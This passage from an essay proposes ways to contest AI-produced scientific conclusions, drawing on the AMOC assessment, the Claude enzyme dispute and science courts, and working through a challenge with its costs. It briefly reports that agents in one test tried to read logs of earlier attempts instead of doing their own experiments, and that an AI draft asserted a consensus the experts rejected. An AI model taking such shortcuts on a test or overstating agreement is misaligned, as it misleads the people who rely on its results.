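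Once Lean has accepted a proof, a challenger gains little by looking for a gap in the argument. But Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what mathematicians had in mind. Suppose the definitions accidentally allowed only n operations for an n-by-n grid. Lean would accept the theorem, but it would be true only because nobody can combine n² numbers in n operations. The statement also has to use the right number system, because in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, the permanent equals the determinant, which is easy to calculate, so the claim about the permanent is false there.

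A challenger should therefore read the definitions and check that the proof adds no axioms of its own. Two companies produced formal versions, so someone could also prove in Lean that their statements are equivalent. These checks are sensible for any such proof and are not reasons to doubt these two.

If an AI system concludes that a compound slows cell growth, another laboratory can repeat the experiment, ideally as a registered report. The challenger needs money and a laboratory but does not need the AI system's logs.

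A synthesis of the literature is harder to contest, because no single observation would overturn it. It depends on which papers the writers included, how good they thought each one was and how confident they chose to be. A forecast has the same problem until its outcome is known. In both cases the challenger has to contest judgements, and needs a record of who made them and why.

### An AI-assisted assessment of ocean currents

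*AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (Buck, Caesar and colleagues, 2026) calls such questions "verification-poor" and describes an attempt to answer one with AI. The question concerned the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), a system of currents that carries heat across the Atlantic. Scientists disagree about how stable it is, partly because direct observations, traces of past climates and computer models give conflicting evidence.

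Over five weeks in November and December 2025, 13 climate scientists wrote an assessment with an assistant that ran on Google's Gemini. The assistant drafted an outline, which the scientists rewrote. It expanded their version into a full draft, choosing sources from a collection of about 1,660 papers, and the scientists revised the sections in groups. Finally the assistant merged the sections and a few scientists went over the whole text.

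The finished report had about 7,900 words and 67 references, up from 26 in the AI draft. The software logged 46.5 hours of work over 104 versions. Participants guessed that a comparable task would normally take 100 to 200 hours, but there was no comparison group, and the log didn't include anything they did outside the tool.

Of the AI draft's 131 sentences, 94% had a counterpart in the final report. But 58% of the final report's 288 sentences had no counterpart in the draft, and Buck and colleagues count these as the scientists' contribution. That is a little generous, because the scientists made about 80% of their revisions through the assistant, so Gemini may have worded many of the new sentences. The 58% figure does show how much the first draft left out.

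Two of the corrections were more important than any of these percentages. The scientists contradicted the AI draft's claim of "full scientific consensus" that the AMOC is weakening, and they lowered the level of confidence, from medium to low, that human activity has caused the weakening. They also added evidence the draft had missed, from ocean measurements and air-sea heat exchange, that the circulation may have been more stable than people thought.

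An AI system had reported a consensus that the experts who checked it did not recognise. Less careful readers could have let the claim into a policy document, and other AI systems could have repeated it.

A challenger could enter this process at several points. The outline contains the report's questions, so a challenger could propose a missing one. The evidence is limited to the collected papers, so a challenger could submit another paper or ask why the assistant passed one over. The best target is probably a confidence level, because it is a single judgement and the tool's version history shows when it changed.

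The challenger could also ask whether the AI draft had anchored the scientists, keeping them closer to it than if they had started from scratch. Four of the 13 thought it had and three thought it hadn't. A second group could assess the same papers without seeing any draft, and the arbiter could compare the two groups' confidence levels. The second group should be independent, because the 13 scientists co-authored the paper evaluating the tool with staff of Google DeepMind, which built it.

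### The enzyme dispute

In September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system with "only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours searching DNA databases for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They picked out 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed these to 20, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026). One of the 20, found in viruses that infect bacteria, is next to a long row of repeated DNA. The layout resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system from which biologists developed a gene-editing tool, but nobody yet knows what the new system does.

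Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, told The New York Times that his team had already found the pattern and had been sharing its research with Claude. The Irish Times also ran the story, as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Mestre's team had studied the enzymes for four years without publishing, and he worried that Anthropic had trained later models on what the team had told Claude. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) reports Anthropic's reply that it doesn't train Claude on user transcripts and that its biologists can't see them.

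Hunt's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) covered the dispute for CNN in October. Mestre told CNN that Anthropic's result was "essentially the same finding" as his own. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

Other biologists objected to the word "discovery". In a widely shared post, Lucas Harrington argued that noticing an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the discovery comes from working out what it does. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) summarises the argument.

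These are separate disputes, and different people hold the evidence for each.

| Question | Evidence needed | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the pattern exist? | DNA sequences, and a repeat of the laboratory work | Largely open to any laboratory |
| Who noticed it first? | Dated drafts and analyses | Mestre's team and Anthropic |
| How far did people guide the search? | The first prompt and the agents' full transcripts | Anthropic |
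| Did Claude learn of it from Mestre? | Records of the training data | Anthropic |

Nobody seriously disputes that the pattern exists, since Mestre's complaint depends on it. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, offers some evidence about how much humans guided the work. It cites session transcripts in which Claude recognised the repeats by reading the DNA directly. As Bot Mutiny points out, it also distinguishes a first phase that ran "without human intervention" from a later one in which the scientists directed the analysis. The account is reasonable, but all six authors work for Anthropic.

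An arbiter could have made progress on the remaining questions. Mestre kept drafts of his dissertation on a private Claude account, according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026). With his permission, the arbiter could have compared the drafts' dates with those of Anthropic's search, without publishing anything. Mestre's team also privately called the enzymes "jumbotrons". If that word appeared beside reverse transcriptases in Claude's training data, it would be strong evidence for his suspicion. Its absence would be weaker evidence against it, because the data could contain the idea without the nickname.

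The arbiter could also have given the original prompt to fresh agents and counted how often they chose the same system. The first search used about 216 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. At $10 per million tokens, repeating it would cost around $2,200.

Such reruns need care, because the answer is now on the internet. Rowstron and Chadha (2026), in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, tested AI agents in simulated worlds with invented laws of nature. When the logs of earlier attempts were visible, some agents tried to read them instead of doing their own experiments, so the attempts were no longer independent. Rowstron and Chadha had to isolate each run, and they recommend keeping records that show which observation came from which experiment.

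Nothing like this has happened in the enzyme dispute. Both sides made statements to reporters, Anthropic posted a preprint, and Mestre stopped using Claude. Recul noted that, as of mid-October, no outsider could compare the two sides' evidence.

### Why the science court never opened

In his 1967 *Science* article, *Proposal for an Institution for Scientific Judgment*, the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed an institution for disputes that scientists and the public couldn't resolve, based on the principle that the person who argues a case shouldn't also judge it. In 1976 a presidential advisory task force developed this into a plan for an experimental "science court". Advocates for each side would list their factual claims and cross-examine one another. The judges would be able scientists from neighbouring fields with no stake in the dispute. They would publish a ruling on the facts and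 leave policy to elected officials.

Critics replied that facts and values don't separate so neatly, and that people would give a panel's ruling more authority than it deserved. In 1977, when Minnesota farmers were fighting a high-voltage power line, Governor Rudy Perpich offered them a science court on its health effects. The farmers also wanted to debate whether the line was needed. The two sides never agreed on terms, and the court never sat. Kantrowitz later ran small public versions at Dartmouth College, but no government set up a permanent one.

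I think the Minnesota farmers had a point.

A ruling on the health effects could have been accurate and still have left out what they cared about most. The side already getting its way also has little reason to take part. Anyone who wants to challenge an AI-produced consensus will face the same problem, because most researchers will see no need to reopen the question.

### When one side picks the challengers

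In 2025 the US Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, chose five researchers known for doubting mainstream climate science to write a critical review of it. The Climate Working Group, made up of John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer, worked in private for about two months. The Department of Energy published their report in July, on the day the Environmental Protection Agency proposed to withdraw its finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public.

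More than 85 scientists, organized by Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp, responded with a review of over 400 pages. They accused the group of selecting evidence and misrepresenting studies. The group's defenders replied that large climate assessments rarely include such sceptics, that Wright had not controlled the conclusions, and that the department had invited public comments. The complaint about exclusion deserves an answer, since a field can become too comfortable with its own view, but appointing five people from one side doesn't provide one. Nobody in the group represented the mainstream view, and no arbiter ruled on the objections. The department dissolved the group in September, the same week the comment period closed.

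Two advocacy groups had sued, and in January 2026 a federal judge, William Young, ruled that the department had violated the US law requiring federal advisory committees to have balanced membership, meet openly and publish their records. The ruling concerned how the department had run the group, not whether its science was right. Still, the way Wright had picked the challengers gave everyone else an easy reason to ignore them, even on any point where they were correct.

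### The steps of a challenge

A procedure for contesting AI-produced conclusions could borrow most of its steps, though nobody appears to have run them together.

| Step | Closest thing people have tried | Still only a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Filing | Comments sent to journals | A common threshold for challenges to AI-produced conclusions |
| Access | Data and code opened to paid critics | Agents' logs deposited in advance, and computing power for challengers |
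| Arbiter | Arbiters in adversarial collaborations and the Red Team Challenge | An arbiter from a list that neither side controls |
| Agreed test | Cogitate's preregistered predictions | A joint test of an AI-written synthesis |
| Publication | In-principle acceptance by journals | A promise to link the verdict to the original claim |
| Verdict | Rulings on errors, and separate discussions by adversaries | One ruling with a minority statement |
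| Reopening | The second experiment in the 2001 protocol | Conditions that reopen a case automatically |

Anyone should be able to file a challenge, including someone whose AI system found the problem, if a named person takes responsibility for it. Screeners should judge the evidence, not the challenger's credentials. Thomas Herndon was a student when he found the error in Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet. A filing could name the exact claim and the version of the system that produced it, describe a result that would show the claim is wrong, and include one piece of evidence that a screener can check within a day.

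The developer should deposit the prompts, code, sources and complete logs when it publishes the conclusion. If it waits until somebody complains, it may have already retired the model and will have a reason to hand over records selectively. The challenger also needs enough computing power to rerun the work. If the logs contain private or dangerous information, the arbiter could read them confidentially.

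A scientific society could draw up a list of possible arbiters, let each side strike out names, and then pick one of the rest at random. The candidates should disclose any money from AI companies. Neighbouring fields are a good place to find arbiters, as Kantrowitz thought, though someone from too distant a field may not be able to check the arguments.

It is less obvious who should defend the conclusion, because a consensus produced by AI may have no author, even if thousands of people use it. The developer's scientists could do it, but they may know little about the subject. A researcher whose work builds on the conclusion seems a better choice, since they have something to lose and probably know the evidence. Assigning an AI to defend the conclusion is a last resort, for the same reasons that assigning a devil's advocate is.

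The two sides then agree on a test and write down what each outcome would mean. A journal reviews the plan and promises to publish. The arbiter should uphold the challenge, reject it or leave it unresolved, and give reasons. The side that disagrees can write a minority statement of fixed length. New data or an error in the test should reopen the case, but a newer model repeating the old conclusion should not, because it may have inherited the same mistake.

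### A challenge worked through

Suppose several AI systems review 140 studies and agree that starting school an hour later raises exam results by 0.10 standard deviations (a measure of how widely results spread). Most researchers accept this, and education ministries begin to cite it. An economist suspects that many of the schools that moved to a later start also received extra money, and that the true effect is about 0.02. She files a challenge citing three studies that didn't adjust for funding, although the AI systems recorded that they did.

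The defender is an education researcher who advised a ministry to adopt later starts. The two sides agree on two tests. The first is an audit in which people will reread 60 of the 140 studies, chosen at random. The second uses unreleased exam results from a region that decided by lottery which schools would start later. Because of the lottery, extra funding should be about equally common in both groups of schools.

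| Weeks | Work | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Two screeners check the filing | $1,000 |
| 3–6 | The sides get the logs and choose an arbiter, who works 20 days over the whole case | $16,000 |
| 7–10 | The sides design the tests (15 paid days each over the whole case) | $18,000 |
| 11–18 | A journal reviews the plan | None |
| 19–28 | Two people reread each of the 60 studies | $18,000 |
| 19–28 | A statistician analyses the lottery data on a secure system | $15,000 |
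| 19–28 | The AI systems repeat the synthesis 20 times | $3,000 |
| 29–34 | The arbiter writes the verdict | Included above |
| | Reserve for a further test | $9,000 |
| | Total | $80,000 |

These costs are assumptions, and eight weeks for the journal is optimistic. The lottery estimate will have a standard error of 0.03, which measures how far chance is likely to move it. If x is the estimate, the likelihood ratio in favour of the AI systems' figure over the economist's is:

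**likelihood ratio = exp[(0.08 ÷ 0.03²) × (x − 0.06)]**

Here 0.08 is the difference between the two predictions and 0.06 is the midpoint between them. The sides agree that a ratio of 10 to 1 in either direction will decide the question. An estimate of about 0.086 or more therefore supports the AI systems, one of 0.034 or less supports the economist, and anything in between leaves the size of the effect unresolved.

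If one side's figure is exactly right, this test will favour that side about 68% of the time, favour the other side about 1% of the time, and settle nothing the remaining 31%. Cutting the 31% to 7% would take more than twice as many schools, which is more than the lottery included. Both sides should know this before they spend the money.

Suppose the readers find an adjustment for funding in only 27 of the 60 studies, whereas the AI systems had recorded one in 45. The systems reach their original conclusion in 19 of the 20 repeats, but the arbiter notices that they misread the same studies each time, so their consistency is weak evidence that the conclusion is right. The lottery estimate of 0.05 favours the economist's figure by only 2.4 to 1, so someone who gave the AI systems' figure a 90% chance of being right and hers 10% should now give the systems' figure 79%.

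The synthesis misdescribed 18 of the 60 studies, so the arbiter upholds the challenge to it but leaves the size of the effect unresolved. In a minority statement, the defender points out that the true effect could well be 0.05, which neither side predicted and which might still justify a later start. The case will reopen when the region releases another year of results. The economist hasn't shown that later starts don't work, but ministries can no longer cite the synthesis as if it had settled the matter.

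### AI research moves too fast

Thirty-four weeks is a long time to spend challenging a synthesis that AI systems wrote in an afternoon, and Cogitate took even longer, at seven years. By the time the arbiter rules, the developer may have replaced the model and researchers may have moved on to other work.

Not every challenge would take that long. A specialist might check a formal definition in days, and the audit in the example could have gone ahead without the lottery data. People also rely on some conclusions for years, so a verdict after eight months is useful to a ministry still setting school timetables by the original claim. In the meantime, the journal or database that carries the conclusion could attach a notice that a challenge has passed screening.

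The challenge should be tied to the claim, so that it still applies if the developer releases a new version of the AI. The developer can then either withdraw the claim or defend it. A formal challenge is still too slow when people have to act within days, as in an epidemic. AI can speed up the reading and analysis on both sides, but a test that depends on next year's exams has to wait for them.

### Challengers depend on the developer

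The objection about access is harder to answer. In the enzyme dispute, Anthropic is a party and also holds the transcripts and training records. A developer in that position could refuse to share them, or share only those that help its case.

Journals and funders could decline to treat a conclusion as established until the developer deposits its records, and an arbiter could publish a verdict of "not assessable" when records are missing. This would give developers that want scientific credit a reason to cooperate, but it might not influence those that only want to sell a product.

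A challenger can often test an AI system's conclusion without the developer's help. The economist could have reread the studies and analysed the lottery without seeing any logs. But nobody can find out from a new experiment whether Claude learned about an enzyme from a user's conversation. To check claims about how an AI system reached its conclusion, the challenger depends on the developer, or on a regulator with the power to demand the records.

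### Cheap challenges could swamp the arbiters

An AI system can write a plausible challenge for almost nothing, but answering it properly might cost $80,000. The maintainer of curl ended the project's payments for bug reports because of a flood of AI-written submissions.

Suppose 1,000 challenges arrive in a year and 20 of them are sound. An AI screener passes 80% of the sound ones and 5% of the rest, so human screeners receive 65 challenges, 16 of them sound. Checking them at $1,000 each costs $65,000. If 10,000 challenges arrive and still only 20 are sound, 515 get through, and checking them costs $515,000. A better AI screener would help, but it might share the blind spots of the system that produced the conclusion and so reject the challenges that matter most.

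Reading a sample of the rejected filings won't reliably reveal the sound challenges that the AI screener wrongly rejected. In the smaller example, there are four among 935 rejections, so someone who read 50 rejections at random would have only about a 20% chance of finding any of them.

A deposit would work better. If the AI screener rejects a challenge, the challenger could pay, say, $200 towards a human reading and get the money back if the screener was wrong. People who believe in their evidence would often pay, and someone with 500 machine-written filings probably wouldn't. Challengers who can't afford the deposit could ask two researchers to vouch for them instead.

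A deposit won't deter a company that wants an inconvenient finding to look contested for as long as possible. Screeners should therefore merge filings that make the same objection and refuse to hear it again unless one of the conditions for reopening applies.
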